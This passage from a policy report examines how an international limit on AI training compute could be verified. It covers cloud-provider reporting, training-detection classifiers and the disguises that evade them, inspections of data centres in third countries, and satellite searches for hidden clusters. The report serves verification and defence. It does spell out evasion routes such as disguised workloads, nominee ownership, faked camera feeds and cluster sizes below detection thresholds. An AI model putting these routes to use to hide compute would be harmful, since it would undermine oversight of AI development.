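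Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information in the way that financial institutions do to spot fraud. To reveal the run in this example, each provider's report would need to include:

- the customer's ultimate parent, identified in the same way by every provider
- the type and number of chips, and the hours and dates of use
- who paid, if it was not the customer
- any other data centres with which the chips exchanged large amounts of data.

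If the Japanese provider's report named only the subsidiary, that one omission would be enough to hide the violation. The parent's known total would be 800 chips and 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit.

Reporting twice a year would also be too slow. At 40% utilisation, the 1,200 chips would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP after 24 days. A run that started on 1 January would end before February, and the developer could copy the weights abroad months before the mid-year report. With a daily running total and an alert at half the limit, investigators would learn of the run after 12 days and have another 12 to act.

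Even a correct total would not prove a violation, because the subsidiaries might be training three separate models, each within the limit. The verifier would have to ask the developer what it was doing and check the answer.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use chips differently. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Inference is less regular because users send requests at different times. Training also takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text, because the chips also have to calculate how to adjust the model's weights.

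Researchers have used these differences to detect training without reading any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers (programs that sort work into types) that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power, network traffic and how busy the chips were.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected from nine standard chip readings, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded the readings every second over about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. The hardest disguises were designed by studying an earlier version of the classifier. When the classifier had not been trained on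 one of these disguises, it detected only 43–87% of the training that used it. But when training used several chips at once, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs.

Those results are encouraging, but the largest machines in the tests had only eight chips. All the runs together took about 117 chip-hours, which 400 chips would use up in 18 minutes.

False alarms would also be a problem. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training work as training. If that rate held for whole customers, a search of 1,000 customers who were not training and 10 who secretly were would produce about 30 false alarms along with the 10 real cases. An alarm would justify asking the customer questions, but not cutting off its access.

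A provider can use these readings to check its customers, but an outside verifier would also have to trust the provider. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls the machines can forge the readings or replay old ones. They instead clamped a probe around an H200's power cables and, from five-second recordings, could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%. The verifier would need physical access to install such probes, and the results come from only one chip.

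A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated power readings from a data centre. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

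In small training tests, the disguise also increased the computing power needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. If the same increase applied to large runs, a model that took 1,200 H100s 24 days to train would take them 47 to 88 days with the disguise. The extra chip-hours would appear on the provider's bills, so the disguise would make the customer easier to catch in a capacity audit.

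Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips, and other workloads with a similar rhythm can set off their detector. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify a workload from its power use if a government was trying to hide it. The newer studies give some reason for optimism, but none tested a real data centre whose operator was helping a government to cheat.

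Usage records also don't show what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues note that a provider can't verify either without access to the customer's code and data. This matters little for a limit on total FLOP, but it would matter a great deal for an agreement that banned certain kinds of model.

### Customers who hide behind others

A nominee owner holds shares on behalf of someone else, so, as with the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary described earlier, a KYC check that relied on the company register could be done carefully and still identify the wrong owner.

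Payments are harder for a customer to explain away. At the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, renting 400 B300s would cost about $2 million a month. A new company with no products or investors would need another source for that money. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that intelligence agencies use financial information to look for chip rentals. A provider can see which account paid it, but usually only a bank or a government could trace the money further.

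A customer might also be a real company that trains a model for someone else and hands over the weights. The provider's records would correctly show who rented the chips, but not who the model was for. Providers could require customers to declare such clients, but would have trouble checking the declarations.

The client's identity would matter less under a training limit than it does under export controls. To enforce those controls, US officials need to know whether the client is Chinese. Under an agreement that limited everyone's training, a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be too large whoever received the model. Identity would become important if a client hired several contractors to train parts of one model, because the contractors would have no common owner to link them.

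### Providers who would rather not ask

A provider that discovers a problem may lose a customer worth millions of dollars a month, which gives it a reason not to look. US export guidance already warns companies against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans. Audits help because an auditor can see that the provider never asked. But an auditor who depends on the provider for future work has an incentive to be lenient, so it would be better if someone else chose and paid the auditor.

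Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as a secret AI project and see whether a chip owner will rent to them. Providers would then have to worry that any suspicious customer might be an investigator. In a third country, though, a sting would normally need help from the local police.

Honest providers and customers may also have good reasons to object to reporting. Heim and colleagues point out that strict privacy laws mainly protect people, while the largest users of AI chips are companies. Trade secrets are the bigger concern, because a rival could infer from the size and timing of a rental that a new model is coming. Several large cloud companies also develop AI, so a provider should send its records to a central body instead of sharing them with competitors.

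The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used do not include weights or training data. More detailed measurements could be sensitive because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. A verifier would need only the conclusion of the analysis, so Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensor data confidentially and building small computing clusters that the parties could secure together, though such a system does not exist yet.

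### Who would receive the reports?

The host state is the obvious legal recipient of a provider's records, because it can order providers in its territory to keep them and punish those that lie. In the invented example, however, Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan would each learn of 400 chips, and none would have reason to suspect a larger run.

Avellar and Grunewald would send the reports to BIS. This has some precedent in BIS's programme for approved foreign data centres, which it has since abolished. Under that programme, BIS could ask operators for detailed information about their customers, and the host country had to promise to keep the technology secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). If the providers had reported to BIS, it could have added up all three rentals. But China would see only what the United States chose to share, as with reports under the November rule.

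The providers could instead report to both governments. Each government could then calculate the totals itself, but would also learn a great deal about the other's companies. American developers would presumably object to the Chinese government seeing how many chips they rented in Malaysia, and Malaysia might not want its data centres to report to two foreign powers.

A joint body would be better placed to add up the totals. Scher describes a verification authority with staff from countries that have signed the agreement. To protect trade secrets, one office could replace each parent company's name with a number before analysts added up its chip-hours. The analysts would learn the name only if the total passed an agreed level. The host state could keep the full contracts and carry out any on-site investigation.

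This would still require the host state's permission, because a provider can't send customer records abroad if local law forbids it. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules. The United States and China could each make reporting a condition of selling their chips. The United States has already applied know-your-customer (KYC) requirements to individual countries or deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

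## Who could inspect a data centre in a country outside the deal?

American and Chinese inspectors could not lawfully enter a data centre in a third country without its government's permission. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no rights or obligations for a third state without that state's consent. Malaysia, for example, could refuse entry to inspectors even if Washington and Beijing had agreed that they could visit data centres in Johor. The United States never ratified the convention, but it generally accepts this rule as customary law.

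A company can let private visitors into its data centres without a treaty, as Megaspeed did when staff from its supplier, Nvidia, visited. Foreign government officials need more than the company's invitation, because an official inspection exercises one state's authority on another's territory. When US Commerce Department agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, Singaporean officers went with them.

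The two governments could try four routes, separately or together:

| Route | Who consents | Who inspects | What it covers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host joins the agreement | Host state | A joint body, or American and Chinese inspectors | Every site above an agreed size | The host may refuse to join |
| The host signs a separate inspection agreement | Host state | American and Chinese inspectors | Sites on an agreed list | Chips at other sites |
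| Inspection is a condition of buying chips | Buyer, with the host's permission for visits | Auditors or officials | Chips sold on those terms | Older chips and other suppliers |
| Each party answers for its own companies | The party and its company | The party's regulator, with evidence for the other side | Sites its companies own or rent | Hidden customers and local developers |

### The host joins

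Inspectors would get the widest access if the host country became a full member. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a new member would have 120 days to locate every group of chips above 16 H100e in its territory and move them to declared sites. It would also give the agreement's technical body a list of the chips, updated every 90 days. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve in writing before anyone started a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

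A member could also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site it suspected. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, and meanwhile officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But the United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, would both have to approve each one. If China suspected an American company's data centre in Malaysia, the United States could block the inspection.

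Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for full membership. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends its own inspectors to check it. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities this way. Under the standard agreement, a country can object to particular inspectors. A host would probably find a joint body's staff much easier to accept than US or Chinese officials.

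The IAEA mostly has to establish how much nuclear material a country has and where it is. A chip inspector would also need to know what the chips were doing, which could mean looking at the work of companies from several countries. A host country that wanted investment from those companies would have to promise them that inspectors would not pass their secrets to the inspectors' home countries.

The nuclear precedent also shows the limits of membership. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons.

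### A separate inspection agreement

A host country could allow inspections without taking on the other duties of membership. Seven European countries did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany allowed inspections of American bases, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia allowed inspections of Soviet ones, although none of the seven was a party to the treaty.

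Article XI gave each side the right to inspect bases in these host countries as well as on the other's territory. The treaty could not bind the hosts, so on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed, the five Western countries signed an agreement with the United States that let Soviet inspectors in. The five countries also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union.

Under the arrangement, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Neither side could use more than half of a year's inspections in any one host country. Inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the host country, and their escorts then had to get them there within nine hours.

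A similar agreement could let the US and China inspect listed data centres in Malaysia. The INF Treaty allowed each side at most ten inspections a year in any one host country. That would be too few for Malaysia, which has 55 approved data-centre projects in operation, because inspectors would need five and a half years to visit each one once.

The INF hosts were also military allies of the country under inspection, which owned the missiles and could order its own soldiers to open the gates. A data centre, by contrast, may belong to a Malaysian company, hold a Singaporean company's chips and have a Chinese tenant. An agreement would have to oblige all three to cooperate. The missiles were also many feet long and came from a few known factories, whereas a thousand chips fit in 125 servers.

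Taiwan would need a special arrangement because most governments, including Washington's, do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, but China would have to accept one that did not treat Taiwan as a country.

### Inspection as a condition of sale

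A supplier can refuse to sell chips unless the buyer agrees in the sales contract to be inspected. The host country would also promise not to block the visits. This gives the US and China leverage over a host country that wants chips but doesn't want to join the deal.

Nuclear suppliers have long made inspection a condition of supply. Article III of the NPT bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material. The agency therefore inspects particular facilities in India and Pakistan, although neither has joined the treaty. Both countries have other facilities that it can't inspect. Chips would present the same problem if a host country let inspectors into one data centre but not another.

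Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now includes both the United States and China, has generally required buyers to put all their nuclear material under inspection. But the United States won an exemption for India in 2008, and China built more reactors in Pakistan despite this rule, arguing that an older contract allowed it. American and Chinese chip suppliers would face the same temptation to make exceptions for friendly countries.

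The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions more broadly. Article 4 made members stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and members later had to stop exporting them too. A non-member could keep trading if it supplied data and the members agreed it was complying. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The trade restrictions probably helped, but there were also good substitutes for the chemicals, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch.

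The exception for countries that complied without joining would work well for chips. Malaysia could stay outside the agreement, perhaps to avoid a formal commitment to either power, and still buy chips if it opened its data centres to inspectors. The United States and China would have to agree on who decided whether Malaysia had complied.

The Montreal Protocol's members also considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. An AI model trained in a country outside the deal poses the same problem, because a buyer can't tell from the finished model which chips its developer used.

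A more important difference is that a chip supplier's leverage may not last as long. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, and a leaking refrigerator needs more refrigerant, so the supplier can keep insisting on inspections. An AI chip can run for years after the sale. A host with enough chips for a banned run may not care about losing the next delivery, although a cloud company that wants to stay competitive probably would.

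The condition would also work only if China imposed it on Huawei's chips, or buyers that disliked inspections could switch to those.

### Each party answers for its own companies

China could order Alibaba to report all the computing power it rents abroad and to show American verifiers its contracts, usage records and training code. Nobody would have to enter Malaysia for this. If its lease allowed, Alibaba could also log in to its rented chips from Beijing and rerun part of a declared job while the verifiers watched. The United States would have to do the same with its own companies.

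Scher and colleagues' draft already has a version of this duty, because members would have to stop anyone in their jurisdiction from exceeding the training limit. For restricted research, they give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each country would have to prohibit its own part. If the third country were outside the agreement, the first two would still be responsible for their parts.

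This route depends heavily on each government's honesty. If Beijing had approved a secret Alibaba training run, it would have no reason to make the company declare it. Records from the data centre's operator could help the United States check the declaration, but the operator would need the host country's permission to release them. The route also would not cover a Malaysian developer with no American or Chinese owner, and companies could still hide behind intermediaries.

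### American data centres abroad

China would want any agreement to cover American companies' data centres in third countries. If it covered only data centres in the United States, an American developer could run a banned job in Abu Dhabi as easily as a Chinese developer could in Johor. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the gap could be large.

The US government has considerable power over these companies. The 2018 CLOUD Act already lets American authorities demand data that a US provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. A new law could require the same companies to declare the chips they hold abroad and admit Chinese inspectors. But Malaysia could refuse the inspectors entry, and its laws would protect local customers whose data was stored in the data centre.

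The November chip rule's exemption for American-owned companies would make it harder to convince China that Washington would treat American sites like any others. In Thailand, the exemption could give Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local competitors, according to an industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

A fairer agreement would cover data centres regardless of who owned them. Chinese inspectors could visit American-run sites in Malaysia, and American inspectors could visit sites where Chinese companies rent chips. The United States would probably resist, because Chinese inspectors would get close to some of its companies' most valuable technology. But it could hardly expect Malaysia to open data centres used by Chinese companies while American-run sites there stayed closed.

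Third countries could also help enforce an agreement. Scher and colleagues mention the option of putting important AI infrastructure there so that it could be seized or destroyed if its owner's government withdrew from the agreement. The host would then hold chips from both powers as security, and would need to be strong enough to resist either one if it wanted its chips back.

### What an inspector would do

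Avellar and Grunewald describe a visit in which the company first sends the inspectors its inventory, a plan of the racks, records of the chips' arrival, and the names and credentials of the staff who will show them round. At the site, the inspectors choose a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the inventory. They photograph what they find, recording the time and location, and report any discrepancies.

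Inspectors' checks on the people they meet matter as much as their checks on the chips. In the staged Super Micro inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm who their guides are, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works, using attestation if necessary.

Inspectors could check a random sample of servers instead of testing every machine. Suppose a data centre has declared 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, and has secretly removed 125 of them, or 1,000 chips. If inspectors picked 25 of the declared servers at random, they would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one that was missing or fake. The inspectors would have to choose the servers themselves, after arriving.

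Inspectors could leave seals on the racks and cameras at the exits to stop a company from shipping servers out after the visit. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear sites between visits. The company would have to account for a broken seal, but the break would not prove a violation, because a technician might have replaced a faulty chip. Seals and cameras show only that the chips have stayed in place, so inspectors would need the power measurements or usage records described earlier to find out what the chips are computing.

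A host country might prefer video inspections, because no foreign official would have to enter the country. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. Fixed cameras can monitor a room continuously, or staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go. They rate the effectiveness of both versions as medium and that of physical visits as high.

The main danger with video is a fake feed, which AI can now generate in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several safeguards:

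- Each camera signs its video with a secret key and stands in view of another camera, so that the second records any tampering with the first.
- The auditor controls the encrypted connection and makes unexpected requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.
- Laser scanners watch the same area, so a cheat would have to fool two different kinds of sensor.

The equipment isn't quite ready. Avellar and Grunewald found that companies can't buy cameras that meet the IAEA's standard, and could not confirm that a promising commercial model records the time and location in its video. The United States and China would also have to agree on who makes the cameras and who holds their keys. Even if both had examined a camera, the host country would still worry if it sent pictures of sensitive buildings to two foreign governments.

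Physical inspections could start much sooner than most chip-based methods. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if they had access. They add that fewer governments would have to cooperate if AI chips were concentrated in fewer countries. Export controls can therefore make verification easier, but they also give countries without chips less reason to support verification.

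### What the host states want

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It wants to keep both its American and Chinese customers, but it also needs American chips. Two days after Washington announced the November rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with it.

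He had already announced a Malaysian law on 12 November. It would require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari said the government needed to know where each data centre was and which companies were behind it. Some companies had rented space in Malaysia, imported chips and later re-exported them. The Digital Ministry is examining whether it can use existing laws against this.

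Later that month, Johari said the law would cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026). His ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, but planned to collect them under the new requirements. An analyst at the Malaysian research firm MBSB told the newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

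The plan would help a verifier, because even the Malaysian government currently lacks much of this information. But it would leave out Huawei's chips. The minister did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warned that a lack of physical audits could undermine the law.

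Electricity figures would be a poor substitute for inspections. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use 0.7 megawatts. Removing them from a data centre that draws 100 megawatts would change the total by less than 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. The figures would be more useful for catching a company that had imported thousands of chips but used almost no power.

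Malaysia seems to want to answer foreign questions itself. Johari said US authorities could "always check with the government" if they needed confirmation. His government has also become more willing to investigate. On 12 November he said it had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. By 24 November agencies were checking the company, and Johari referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that the ministry was also preparing to warn operators about firms on the US blacklist.

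These changes suggest that American pressure works, at least on disclosure. Letting foreign officials inspect data centres would be a much larger concession. Malaysia might accept a joint visit led by its own officers, particularly if it received the same findings as the United States and China.

Singapore has gone further in practice, with the joint visit to Megaspeed and the fraud charges against the Aperia companies. It depends on its reputation as a safe place to trade, and companies that lie to suppliers could damage that reputation. This may make it more willing than its neighbours to host a pilot inspection, as long as it kept control of the investigation.

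Thailand's data-centre industry is mainly worried about cost. The industry source in The Nation Thailand expects projects to face delays and operators to spend more on checking customers. The source also thinks Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may turn to Chinese chips. Thai operators might accept inspections more readily if passing one let them buy chips as easily as Amazon or Microsoft do.

Indonesia does not seem to have announced a disclosure law like Malaysia's. INF Tech's rental in Jakarta makes Indonesia's national interest fairly clear, because a large Indonesian telecoms company there earns money from a Chinese customer and depends on American hardware. Indonesia traditionally avoids taking sides between the great powers, and it joined BRICS, which includes China, in 2025. It would probably accept an agreement backed by both Washington and Beijing more readily than the current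 American rule.

The United Arab Emirates has tied its AI plans closely to the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi where American companies would run data centres. Even if half the power went to cooling and other equipment, the finished campus could run more than 3 million H100s. The Emirates had already accepted American security conditions in return for investment and chips, so it might well accept inspections too. But China would need access to this campus more than to almost any other foreign site, and the United States might object to Chinese inspectors more strongly than the Emirates would.

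### What happens if the host refuses

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join an agreement led by the United States and China, and would first offer incentives to join. Members could buy AI chips and keep using them for permitted work, under monitoring. They could also receive security benefits and access to shared AI infrastructure. Access to chips would be the most valuable incentive for a country that earns money from hosting data centres.

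Members would normally refuse to sell a non-party AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need approval to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology dates from about 2011, so the restriction would cover chips used in ordinary phones, cars and computers. A country that refused inspections could face permit delays across much of its electronics industry.

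The draft is milder on cloud computing. People in a non-party country could still rent chips inside member countries, because inspectors would be watching those chips. If this proved too permissive, members could stop renting chips to non-parties or even cut off their access to AI models. These rules wouldn't stop a Chinese company from using chips already in a non-party country, so China, as a member responsible for its own companies, would have to forbid that itself.

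The draft encourages, but does not require, members to help detect dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined. The Executive Council could ask such a country for information, but the country would have no legal duty to meet the 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site.

If a non-party appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could escalate to trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centres. The country that acted would have to explain its target publicly and say what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change the government.

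A refusal to open one data centre would be weak grounds for most of these measures. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that a state that won't cooperate has broken the rules. That makes sense when the state has promised to cooperate, but a non-party has made no such promise and may have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting its customers' secrets or a dispute with the US or China.

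A more sensible response would become harsher as the evidence improved. After a refusal, the two governments could ask the host to inspect the site itself and share the results, or propose inspectors from a neutral country. If the host still refused, they could stop chip deliveries to the site's operator, and later to the whole country if its government was protecting the operator. The United States already has a similar plan for export controls. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the United States may blacklist companies or restrict imports if a country tolerates evasion of the November rule.

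### Objections from the hosts

A host such as Malaysia might object that its consent is a formality, and its sovereignty only nominal, if refusing inspection means losing its chip supply. Suppliers can reply that no country has a right to buy their chips, and that buyers of nuclear technology have accepted similar terms for decades. This reply is a good argument for conditions on the chips themselves. It is weaker for the restrictions on ordinary electronics, which have little to do with AI and would punish people who have no say in the matter.

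The host country could partly solve the sovereignty problem by leading the inspections. Its officers would enter first and keep the original records, and foreign inspectors would choose which machines to test. The United States and China would lose some secrecy, because the host would learn which site they suspected. They could limit this by naming the site only a few hours beforehand, as inspectors did under the INF Treaty.

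The fairness objection is harder to answer, because Malaysia would have to open its data centres under rules written by the two countries whose companies created the problem. In the draft, the Executive Council sets overall policy and can veto the technical body's decisions. Other members can recommend changes but can't vote on them unless they join the council.

Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement has to reflect who holds power over AI. They also want quick decisions, which are easier with few members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is arguably less fair, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that the others must give up. A chip agreement would at least put the same training limit on the United States and China as on everyone else. Even so, a host country would have good reason to demand a vote on inspections on its territory, a share of the information and compensation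 for its costs.

The most serious objection is that a host country could suffer a missile strike because of what a foreign tenant was doing in a rented building. Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a host outside the deal and its allies would have made no such promise. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would doubt that training an AI model counts as one.

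Scher and colleagues argue that clear threats deter violations and that written conditions make abuse less likely. But the main control on abuse is a review by the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so if the United States or China carried out the strike, it could block a finding against itself.

The host country can usually stop a run without a military strike, by cutting off the data centre's electricity or ordering the operator to lock the customer out. The United States and China would do better to secure that help in advance, through an agreement that sets out what evidence the host needs and how quickly it must act. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s, so a host that needed a month to decide would be too late.

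## Could hidden data centres be found without the host's help?

Satellites can find most large data centres that nobody is trying to hide, whether or not the host state cooperates. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is much harder to find, and it could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues within a month. The United States and China would need to search from outside if a third country refused to admit inspectors, or if its government didn't know what was in the buildings on its territory.

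### What each method detects

| Method | What it detects | Main limit | Works without the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | Sites below about 10 MW look ordinary | Yes |
| Heat images from orbit | Whether a site is running | Many businesses give off heat | Yes |
| Aircraft and drones | The same things in finer detail | They see only the outside | No, they need its airspace |
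| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Factories have it too | No, the utility holds them |
| Purchase records | Sales of chips and other equipment | Smugglers falsify them | Partly, many are held abroad |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What workers and suppliers know | Small sites employ few people | Partly |
| Signals intelligence | Messages and network traffic | Training traffic stays in the building | Yes, but the signal is weak |

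Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best clue in a satellite image. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100e must shed about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

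Even a clear image may not show whether a data centre contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart note that in 2024 more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to computing other than AI. A cluster could also be in a hidden room of a known data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest checking buildings against their design plans, as nuclear inspectors do, but the host would have to let inspectors in.

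Heat images can help show whether a finished building is in use. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu, a company that sells such images, says it can take them by day or night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building would cover about 160 pixels. In heat images from the older Landsat 8 satellite, which have a resolution of 100 metres, the same building would fill a fifth of one pixel.

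Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW day and night, but so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. The host's utility would also have to hand over the records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them. For the largest sites, though, satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines.

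Purchase records are more promising in an uncooperative country, because chipmakers and server companies in other countries hold many of them. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for finding clusters as small as 16 H100e. That seems optimistic for smuggled chips, given that the paperwork in the Super Micro case allegedly named the wrong user. But data centres also need other specialised equipment, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking its suppliers too.

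*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post named after anti-money-laundering checks, proposes flagging suspicious sites by combining data on matters such as company ownership, imports, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements. An analyst abroad can buy trade data and read job advertisements without the host's permission, but may not be able to get the host's building permits.

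People can reveal sites that satellites would miss. A data centre needs electricians, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might report a hidden one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and travel documents, which would matter most in a host state that had not agreed to protect them. A 1992 American law set a precedent by offering up to 750 visas to scientists from former Soviet states with weapons-related expertise.

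Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is a poor way to detect training itself, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building and only modest, irregular traffic crosses the internet. Intercepted messages between the people running the site might reveal more. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling equipment can help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they only help once the location is already suspected.

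In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (September 2026) concluded that underwater data centres are a harder way to evade an agreement than underground or disguised sites on land. They found that some risk remains, but that monitors would be most likely to detect underwater sites during construction or maintenance.

### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

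Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e. They base this on Joshua Clymer's 2025 data-centre classifier, which recognised every site above 10 MW in the available sample. It missed all the smaller sites, but there were only four, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the classifier could start to fail almost anywhere in that range. How much the perfect score above 10 MW proves depends on how many sites it covers. If there were 30, for example, the classifier could still miss nearly one in ten sites of that size outside the sample. Its usefulness in searching a whole country would also depend on how often it mistook ordinary buildings for data centres.

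Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis of public information. They say smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100e, but they have not tested this. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 H100e and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100.

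Researchers who search with public sources are more cautious. Epoch AI warned that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Clymer's classifier did well at 10 MW, a tenth of that size. The difference makes some sense, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI added that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, so satellites would do little to reveal who is renting chips.

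Newer chips also fit more computing power into each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of power for its computers, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. Its projection for late 2028 works out at almost 2,300 per megawatt. At that density, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100e, and one with 10,000 H100e would need less than 5 MW. If sites below 10 MW were still hard to detect by satellite, those missed would have much more computing power than the ones missed today.

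### How the training limit changes the search

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the size satellites are supposed to detect reliably, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold 625 times smaller.

Other proposals would be easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Al Ramiah and colleagues with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and two, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, with a limit of 10^27. The table shows how large a hidden cluster would have to be to reach each limit within a year.

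| Training limit | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 months | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 80,000 |

Anyone trying to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP quickly would need a site that satellites could probably see, but the chips needed to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP could fit in a shipping container.

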